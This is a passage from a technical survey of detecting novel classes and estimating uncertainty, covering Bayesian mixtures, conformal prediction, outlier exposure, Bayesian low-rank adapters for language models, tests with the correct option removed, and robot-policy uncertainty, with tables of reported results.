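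They tested the recogniser on two subsets of ImageNet. Images arrived one at a time, and the system received the correct label after each prediction. In the small tasks, it started with ten classes and between one and ten images of each. In the large tasks, it started with 64 or 200 well-studied classes. Five new classes appeared in every task. They measured detection with the H-measure, on which 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. They argue that it weighs misses against false alarms in the same way for every method, while AUROC in effect weighs them differently from one method to another. The rival figures are the best H-measure scores that any other method achieved.

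| Known classes at the start | Accuracy | Best rival | Detection | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, smaller collection | 41.3% | 37.9% | 19.1 | 8.1 |
| 10, larger collection | 51.6% | 48.5% | 15.0 | 2.4 |
| 64 | 21.6% | 28.7% | 25.4 | 14.4 |
| 200 | 24.9% | 33.5% | 14.6 | 8.5 |

The recogniser detected new classes better than any rival in all four tasks, though far from perfectly. Overall accuracy was lower when there were many known classes. In the task with 200, the recogniser correctly labelled 47.7% of images from the classes that appeared during the test, while no rival exceeded 20.8%. But it correctly labelled only 24.4% of images from the original classes, compared with 34.0% for the best rival. The researchers had set every method's threshold to catch 60% of new-class images, which weak detectors can do only by mistaking many known-class images for new ones.

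The restaurant process contributed little. When Willes and colleagues replaced it with equal probabilities for all classes, the detection score in the second task fell from 15.0 to 13.5, a change not much larger than the reported margins of error, and accuracy rose slightly to 52.4%. Most of the advantage probably came from the explicit density for new classes and from training on simulated novelty. The process also had little opportunity to improve the results, because it assumes that some classes are much more common than others, while every class in the tests had the same number of images.

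### Image streams without labels

In many applications, nobody supplies the correct label after each prediction. *DP-BOA* (Gu, Teng and He, 2026) describes a classifier for this setting, which assigns each incoming image to an existing class or a new one and then updates itself using that decision. It models each class as a normal distribution with its own centre and shape. It bases the prior for new classes on the labelled ones, using how far apart their centres tend to be and how widely images spread around them.

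This method had the highest overall accuracy on eight of ten image collections. On photographs of 200 bird species, it correctly grouped 51.6% of images from species missing from the training data, compared with 40.9% for the best rival, which also used a model trained on text. This method ended with 175 groups, while one older method produced 924. Higher accuracy on new classes sometimes came with lower accuracy on known ones. On a collection of arachnids, accuracy was 49.4% on novel species, against 29.4% for the best rival, but 53.4% on known species, against 76.6%.

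Gu and colleagues set the concentration to 10⁻⁹. On the bird data, any value from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶ gave an overall accuracy between 52.4% and 53.5%. In the one-feature example, by contrast, a hundredfold change raised the probability of "new" from 1.4% to 59%. The difference is probably because the bird data has 768 features. A millionfold change in the concentration shifts the log odds by 13.8 nats, but if each feature contributed only 0.1 nats of evidence on average, the features would contribute 77 nats in total. The prior on classes therefore matters most for inputs whose features give little evidence for or against a new class.

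The prior on the shape of new classes mattered much more. Its strength is measured in imaginary observations, and raising it from 5 to 50 lowered overall accuracy on the birds from 55.4% to 39.9%. On a collection of assorted animals, accuracy was 40.7% at a strength of 5 and 51.4% at 25, the best value. The researchers set the strength to half the average number of examples per known class, with a cap of 50. This rule came within two percentage points of the best result in all three collections where they tested it.

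### What the concentration can change

Linderman, Chen and Linderman (2025), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, prove that in any model of this kind

ln [P(known | x) / P(new | x)] = C(x) − ln(a/n̄)

where n̄ is the average number of examples per known class. The score C(x) compares the density of x under the known classes with its density under a new class, and does not depend on a. Changing the concentration therefore moves the threshold for an alarm but never changes which of two inputs ranks as more novel. AUROC is the same for every value of a. In the one-feature example, an input at 0 always ranks as exactly as novel as one at 3.8, which is a fairly ordinary member of the second class.

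They also show that the relative Mahalanobis distance, a popular non-Bayesian detector, approximates this score. The detector compares an input's distance from the nearest class with its distance from the training data as a whole. It ranks inputs in almost the same order as the Bayesian mixture when all classes have the same shape and enough examples, and their centres are widely spread.

Letting each class have its own shape produced mixed results. The table gives AUROC values for novel classes similar to the known ones. "Full shapes" allow any correlations between features within a class. "Scaled variances" ignore the correlations but let some classes be more spread out than others.

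| Known images | Highest class probability | Relative Mahalanobis | Mixture, full shapes | Mixture, scaled variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.884 | 0.898 | 0.906 | 0.883 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.803 | 0.802 | 0.792 | 0.781 |
| ImageNet | 0.758 | 0.800 | 0.707 | 0.810 |

The mixtures that improved on the relative Mahalanobis distance did so by only about 0.01. On ImageNet, the full covariance matrix of one class in 768 dimensions has 295,296 distinct entries, which must be estimated from about 1,300 images. The mixture with scaled variances detected novel classes best on ImageNet, but its accuracy on known classes was 76.5%, compared with 80.4% for the relative Mahalanobis method.

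### Prediction sets with a joker

A user can also allow for new classes without assuming a density for them. Conformal prediction returns a set of labels and guarantees that the set contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, point out that existing versions choose only among labels already observed. If labels follow a Chinese restaurant process with a concentration of 100, then after 100 examples the next label has a 50% chance of being new, so these sets contain the correct label at most half the time.

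Xie and colleagues add a "joker" that stands for every unseen label, and leave it out when a test makes a new label implausible. The simplest test uses

(number of labels seen exactly once + 1) / (n + 1)

This is the Good–Turing estimate with a correction for small samples. For the ten marbles, six red and four blue, it equals 1/11, whereas the uncorrected estimate is an implausible 0. For any threshold u, the probability that the next label is new and this value is at most u is no greater than u, whatever the distribution of labels. Other versions of the test also use the input's features.

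The guarantee requires the new example to come from the same source as the earlier ones. It would cover a rare species that turns up in a forest survey, but not photos taken after the camera is moved to another continent. It also holds only on average over all inputs, so the sets may contain the correct label much less often for new classes than for familiar ones.

### An "other" class and training on outliers

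Designers can also train a classifier on assorted images from outside the known classes. One method adds an "other" class for these images. Another, called outlier exposure, keeps the K known classes and trains the network to give each a probability of 1/K on these images.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2021), in *Being a Bit Frequentist Improves Bayesian Neural Networks*, argue that Bayesian networks had fallen behind at detection because their rivals trained on outliers and they did not. The researchers tried four ways of including outliers in Bayesian inference:

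- Give them an extra class of their own.
- Treat every label as a list of probabilities, with equal probabilities for outliers.
- Do this only for the outliers and keep ordinary labels for the known classes.
- Enter each outlier K times, once under each known label.

Adding an extra class for outliers was the simplest method and worked best. Each outlier becomes a labelled example of that class, so Bayes' rule applies unchanged. The researchers report that Bayesian networks can outperform an ordinary network when both are trained on outliers.

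They also think the posterior over weights is still useful, because outliers cover only part of the input space. In a two-dimensional demonstration, they drew outliers from a square around the training data. An ordinary network trained with outlier exposure was suitably uncertain inside the square but overconfident far outside it. Networks with a Laplace approximation were less overconfident there.

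The choice of outliers determines what such a classifier can detect. In the one-feature example, suppose the classifier learns its "other" class from outliers centred at 10 with a standard deviation of 1. An input at −10 is 20 units from the outliers but only 8 from the first known class, so the classifier confidently assigns it to the first class. Li and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained a network to recognise photographs of keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the "other" class. The network could detect bottles and cans as outliers, because they resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines.

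Outlier exposure can also make a network worse at classifying altered images of known classes. Li and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with and without outlier exposure. The network trained with it was better at detecting most collections of novel classes, though not handwritten digits. But it was more than ten percentage points less accurate on altered images, and also less accurate on ordinary ones. They attribute the loss to training the network to be uncertain about a wide range of inputs. The experiment used one small architecture and one set of outliers, so the loss could be smaller or larger elsewhere.

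### Why a density of known inputs is not enough

Density models need no outliers. They estimate p(x), the density of known inputs at x, and treat a low value as a sign of novelty. But the probability of novelty also depends on two other quantities:

P(novel | x) = π q(x) / [π q(x) + (1 − π) p(x)]

Here π is the share of inputs that are novel and q(x) is their density. Suppose π is 1% and p(x) is 0.001. If q(x) is also 0.001, the probability of novelty is 1%, but if q(x) is 1, the probability is 91%. The known inputs alone do not determine π or q(x), so the Bayesian mixtures rely on assumptions about them, such as N(0, 26) for q(x) in the one-feature example.

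A density also depends on the scale of measurement. In that example, known inputs are 3.6 times as dense at 2 as at 0.1. If someone records the cube of the feature instead, the density at the point that was 0.1 becomes 110 times the density at the point that was 2. A detector that flags inputs with low density would then rank the two points in the opposite order, although the images are the same. The ratio q(x)/p(x) doesn't change, because the new scale multiplies both densities by the same factor at each point.

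For these reasons, a better density model can be a worse detector. Li and colleagues described the ImageNet features of a network with one normal distribution per class, then gradually replaced the estimated shapes with identical spheres. As the model fitted the known images less well, it got steadily better at detecting novel ones. They also trained density models of several sizes on photographs of faces, and the models that fitted faces better were not consistently better at detecting CIFAR-10 images. A modern image generator also failed badly as a detector when they used its training loss as the score.

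An input can have high density without being typical. Samples almost never come near the point of highest density, as with the normal prior over a network's many weights. Researchers have proposed detectors that look for typical inputs instead of high-density ones, but Li and colleagues object that typicality has several definitions, which can lead to very different results.

Some knowledge of q(x) would help. When Li and colleagues used the novel images to select the most informative features, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 0.10 on average.

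## Bayesian fine-tuning of language models

A designer who adds a class for the unknown has to decide what unknown inputs look like. A large language model has learned from text about far more subjects than any designer could list, so it might notice without this help when none of the offered answers fits. Researchers usually give such models Bayesian uncertainty during fine-tuning, when they train a general-purpose model further for one task. *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty* (2026) explains that full Bayesian inference is intractable for so many weights, so recent methods place the posterior over a small set of added weights.

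### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes each pretrained weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, B has eight columns and A has eight rows, so training adjusts only 65,536 numbers. These two matrices form an adapter. B starts at zero, so the model starts out identical to the pretrained one. A Bayesian version averages over the adapter weights and keeps W₀ at a single value:

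p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, W₀, A, B) p(A, B | D) dA dB

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) introduced Laplace-LoRA, which fine-tunes as usual and then fits a Laplace approximation to the posterior over the low-rank matrices A and B. Its prior on each entry is an independent normal distribution with mean zero, so it favours small changes to the pretrained model. Laplace-LoRA sets the prior variance to the value that makes the training data most probable.

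*BLoB* (2024) uses mean-field variational inference for A, with a normal prior, and keeps a single value for each entry of B. The sampled networks can therefore differ only along the eight directions that B spans, even in a layer with 4,096 outputs. ScalaBL (2025) keeps single values for the entries of both matrices and puts a distribution over eight scaling factors between them. *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) adds normal noise to a finished adapter. It searches for the largest noise level that worsens the fit to a reference dataset by no more than a small tolerance, and this tolerance takes over much of the prior's role.

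Newer methods change the form of the adapter's distribution. *Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) bases it on sparse Gaussian processes. *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) averages predictions over random on/off masks, and *BaRA* (2026) lets the rank depend on the input. All three keep the pretrained weights fixed.

### From 160 training examples to 10,000

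In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) compared these methods on the same tasks. In one experiment, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, on Winogrande, where the model chooses which of two candidates fills a blank in a sentence. They used the same 1,267 test questions for every training set. The last four columns give the expected calibration error for each number of training examples.

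| Method | Accuracy, 160 | Accuracy, 10,234 | Error, 160 | Error, 640 | Error, 2,558 | Error, 10,234 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adapter | 71.7% | 85.9% | 0.264 | 0.227 | 0.170 | 0.053 |
| Temperature scaling | 71.7% | 85.9% | 0.132 | 0.126 | 0.103 | 0.058 |
| Ensemble of ten adapters | 71.3% | 85.2% | 0.252 | 0.198 | 0.119 | 0.052 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 71.2% | 85.9% | 0.177 | 0.189 | 0.099 | 0.023 |
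| BLoB | 73.9% | 85.0% | 0.126 | 0.108 | 0.066 | 0.035 |
| ScalaBL | 73.4% | 82.5% | 0.152 | 0.125 | 0.041 | 0.023 |

With 160 training examples, BLoB halved the ordinary adapter's calibration error and was slightly more accurate. With 10,234 examples, the ordinary adapter had little calibration error to reduce. Temperature scaling did almost as well as BLoB on the smallest training set, but it used a validation set of 30,164 labelled questions, which someone with only 160 training examples would not have.

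A model can also have low calibration error without having learned the task. On the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion weights, BLoB's calibration error after 640 examples was only 0.016, but its accuracy was 50.1%, no better than chance. The ordinary adapter had a much higher calibration error, 0.401, but got 57.4% right.

Samplawski and colleagues conclude that temperature scaling is the simpler choice for someone who mainly wants calibration and can collect a validation set. They found a clearer benefit from Bayesian methods when the model's uncertainty was used to choose which examples to label next. In that experiment, which started with ten labelled examples and added ten at a time, every Bayesian method except Laplace-LoRA assigned higher probability to the correct answers than ordinary fine-tuning did.

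### Shifted questions and noisy scans

Yang and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 on about 5,000 elementary science questions from the OpenBookQA collection. They then tested it on questions from other sources.

| Test questions | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, Laplace-LoRA | Calibration error, ordinary | Calibration error, Laplace-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | 78.7% | 78.9% | 0.161 | 0.064 |
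| Harder science questions | 67.9% | 69.2% | 0.222 | 0.088 |
| Computer science | 42.0% | 45.1% | 0.342 | 0.158 |
| Engineering | 41.2% | 39.1% | 0.384 | 0.255 |
| Law | 37.4% | 37.3% | 0.352 | 0.247 |
| Health | 48.3% | 49.1% | 0.342 | 0.179 |

Laplace-LoRA reduced calibration error on every subject, but its error on engineering and law was still higher than the ordinary adapter's error on familiar questions.

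Samplawski and colleagues criticize such tests because accuracy on them depends mostly on what the model learned in pretraining. They instead fine-tuned a vision-language model on 1,681 yes/no questions about medical scans and added noise to the test images. Accuracy fell for every method. At the highest noise level, ordinary adapters still gave low-entropy predictions on the questions they got wrong, while the predictions from Laplace-LoRA, BLoB and ScalaBL had much higher entropy. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

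### The prior's scale and the choice of weights

An adapter is sensitive to the scale of its prior because it multiplies two uncertain matrices, A and B. Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026), in *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, show that if every entry of A and B has standard deviation σ and the rank is r, each entry of BA has variance rσ⁴, so doubling σ multiplies the variance by 16. Before fine-tuning, they use the pretrained model's errors on the training examples to estimate a suitable scale. On RoBERTa-large, an older language model, this gave better calibration than choosing the scale by marginal likelihood, as Laplace-LoRA does.

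Yang and colleagues' results suggest that the choice of prior variance can matter more than the choice of layers. They compared a posterior over all the adapters with one over only the output layer's adapter, using the Winogrande set with 2,558 examples. When they chose the prior variance from the training data, the output-layer version had a calibration error of 0.226, barely better than the ordinary adapter's 0.230. When they tuned it on validation data, the error fell to 0.038, slightly better than the 0.048 for all layers. The second test also used less training data and a different stopping point, but the ordinary adapter's error in that test was still 0.249.

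Other experiments give limited support for the same conclusion. In *Calibrated Adaptation* (2026), which uses a prior over matrices with perpendicular columns, calibration improved as the prior became more concentrated and then levelled off. Treating only one of the adapter's factors as uncertain gave 85% of the improvement. *Scalable Variational Bayesian Fine-Tuning of LLMs via Orthogonalized Low-Rank Adapters* (2026) attributes its better calibration mainly to variational training, because other adapters of the same type did worse without it.

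### Questions with the right answer removed

The tests so far contain no novel class. A language model can produce any word, but Yang and colleagues use only its scores for the listed answers, such as A to D, and one of those is correct. Deleting the correct option from four-option questions would make the calibration error at least one third, as for any three-class model shown only novel classes.

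Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, deleted the correct option from 1,118 ten-option mathematics questions. They instructed the models to abstain if no option was valid, and told them that a correct answer scored four points, a wrong answer minus one and abstaining zero. The last column covers only questions the model had answered correctly in every run of the original test.

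| Model | Accuracy, original questions | Chose a wrong option after removal | Same, questions always solved before |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

Under this scoring, a model raises its expected score by choosing any option to which it gives more than a 20% chance of being right. Raising the penalty to two points moved that threshold to 33% but hardly changed the results, so this incentive probably explains little of them.

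The instructions mattered much more. When Kim and Jung mentioned the penalty but not the possibility that every option was wrong, the rate at which Gemini 3.0 Flash chose a wrong option on previously solved questions rose from 9.1% to 31.2%. On 340 questions from mixed subjects, GPT-5-mini chose a wrong option 46.5% of the time even when told that every option might be wrong. Newer models may do better.

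*When No Answer Is Correct* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test, using questions about videos with the right answer removed. On one collection, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose "none of the above" for 60.6% of these questions when that option was available, and GPT-4o for 31.0%. Without the option or any hint, they detected that no answer was correct in 1.4% and 1.0% of cases. The standard prompt told them to select an answer, so these last figures partly measure how closely they follow instructions. A more worrying result for anyone who relies on the models' uncertainty is that their confidence stayed close to its original level after the right answer was removed.

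Earlier tests showed the same weakness. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) reports that replacing an option with "none of the above" harmed accuracy and calibration. *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) reports that most models chose "none of the above" less than half the time when it was correct.

None of these experiments used a Bayesian method. A direct test would delete the correct options from Winogrande or OpenBookQA questions and check whether entropy separates the altered questions from the originals better with BLoB or Laplace-LoRA than with an ordinary adapter. A fair test would also include temperature scaling and an explicit "none of the above" option, so that the model can assign probability to a catch-all hypothesis.

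### Disagreement in larger models

Larger models may show less disagreement for such a test to detect. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, found that epistemic uncertainty can collapse as networks grow, and suggested that a large network may behave like an average of many smaller ones. For example, if the probability of a class has a standard deviation of 0.2 across independent small networks, averages of 16 such networks have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the mean probability is one half, the mutual information falls from about 0.08 nats to 0.005, although the average prediction is the same.

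Kirsch observed the collapse in simple networks and image classifiers, and partly reversed it by splitting a large network into diverse smaller ones. The evidence for language models is less direct. In *On the Construction and Implications of Low-Loss Valleys in LoRA-based Bayesian Inference* (2026), Dold, Sommer and colleagues chose a model with 7 billion weights partly because larger ones already answer the usual test questions confidently, which leaves little epistemic uncertainty to capture. They trained curves connecting separately trained adapters in weight space, and rewarded different predictions along each curve. This raised the mutual information without reducing performance.

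Less disagreement is harmless if the shared prediction is right. In Samplawski and colleagues' tests on harder science questions, the ordinary adapter's calibration error fell from 0.363 for the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.057 for the largest, which has 14 billion weights. But less disagreement also removes a possible warning when the right option is missing.

### Robots given unfamiliar tasks

Some tests of robot control include tasks that are missing from the training data. *Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements of a simulated arm. At first, seven of the ten target tasks had no training demonstrations, and the robot almost always failed them. The paper measures epistemic uncertainty with the variance of a Gaussian process rather than a posterior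 over the model's weights. The Gaussian process has a squared-exponential kernel and is fitted to the model's internal features for the demonstrations.

The experiment compared uncertainty scores before and after adding some demonstrations of the target tasks. The rank correlation between a task's average uncertainty and its failure rate was 0.77 for the Gaussian process and 0.75 for disagreement between two separately trained models. Counting each task's demonstrations gave 0.82. Both scores therefore mainly reflected which tasks the training data covered, which is still useful when those counts are unavailable. They were much worse at predicting which attempts at the same task would fail, with AUROCs of 0.57 and 0.55. A second Gaussian process, using features closer to the model's output, reached 0.61.

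In another experiment, the robot received an instruction from a different task, which named objects absent from the scene. Only the combination of instruction and scene was unfamiliar. The two Gaussian processes detected this mismatch with AUROCs of 0.93 and 1.00, and the pair of models with 0.97. Of these tests, this one is the closest to a question with no right answer, and the result is encouraging. However, the Gaussian process that scored 1.00 also scored 0.97 at detecting a single typo in a word that did not name an object, so the inputs it flags do not always have a serious problem.

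### Cost and the pretrained starting point

Theodore Papamarkou and colleagues argued in 2024 that large-scale AI needs Bayesian deep learning. Yang and colleagues make a narrower case for using it in fine-tuning. The benefits of Bayesian methods in pretraining are unclear because pretraining uses so much data, and large pretrained models are already reasonably well calibrated. Fine-tuned models are often overconfident, learn from far fewer examples and take less computation to train, so Bayesian methods are easier to justify for them.

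Lin and colleagues report that training takes about 1.2 times the computing resources needed for an ordinary adapter. Prediction is a bigger obstacle, because most methods in Samplawski and colleagues' comparison ran the whole model ten times per answer. Laplace-LoRA avoids these repeated runs, but its memory use grew steeply with model size. Yang and colleagues had measured only 1% to 5% extra memory, but that was for fitting the approximation after training, not for making predictions.

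*Scalable Bayesian Inference in the Era of Deep Learning* (2024) makes the more basic objection that nobody can interpret individual weights well enough to design an informative prior for them. With an adapter, the prior also depends on a pretrained model whose uncertainty nobody has computed. Samplawski and colleagues reply in part that a posterior over the adapter still represents uncertainty about the full weight matrix W, because the adapter's update BA is added to W. But this posterior covers only low-rank changes to W. Every other change has a prior probability of zero, so its posterior probability is also zero, however much fine-tuning data there is.

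The usual prior also does not account for how much text the model learned a subject from. Kuśmierczyk and colleagues approximate the prior variance of an output as rσ⁴ times the squared length of the output's gradient with respect to the adapted weights. This variance grows with the output's sensitivity to those weights, so a question on an obscure subject starts with more uncertainty only if its answer is more sensitive to them.

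A language model can also be overconfident before fine-tuning. Qwen3-8B, for example, initially answered 51.1% of the Winogrande questions correctly, about the rate of guessing. Its average negative log probability for the correct answer was 1.66, whereas assigning 50% to each answer would have given 0.69 (lower is better). An adapter can correct this overconfidence when the training examples reveal it, but those examples may contain no information about other kinds of questions.
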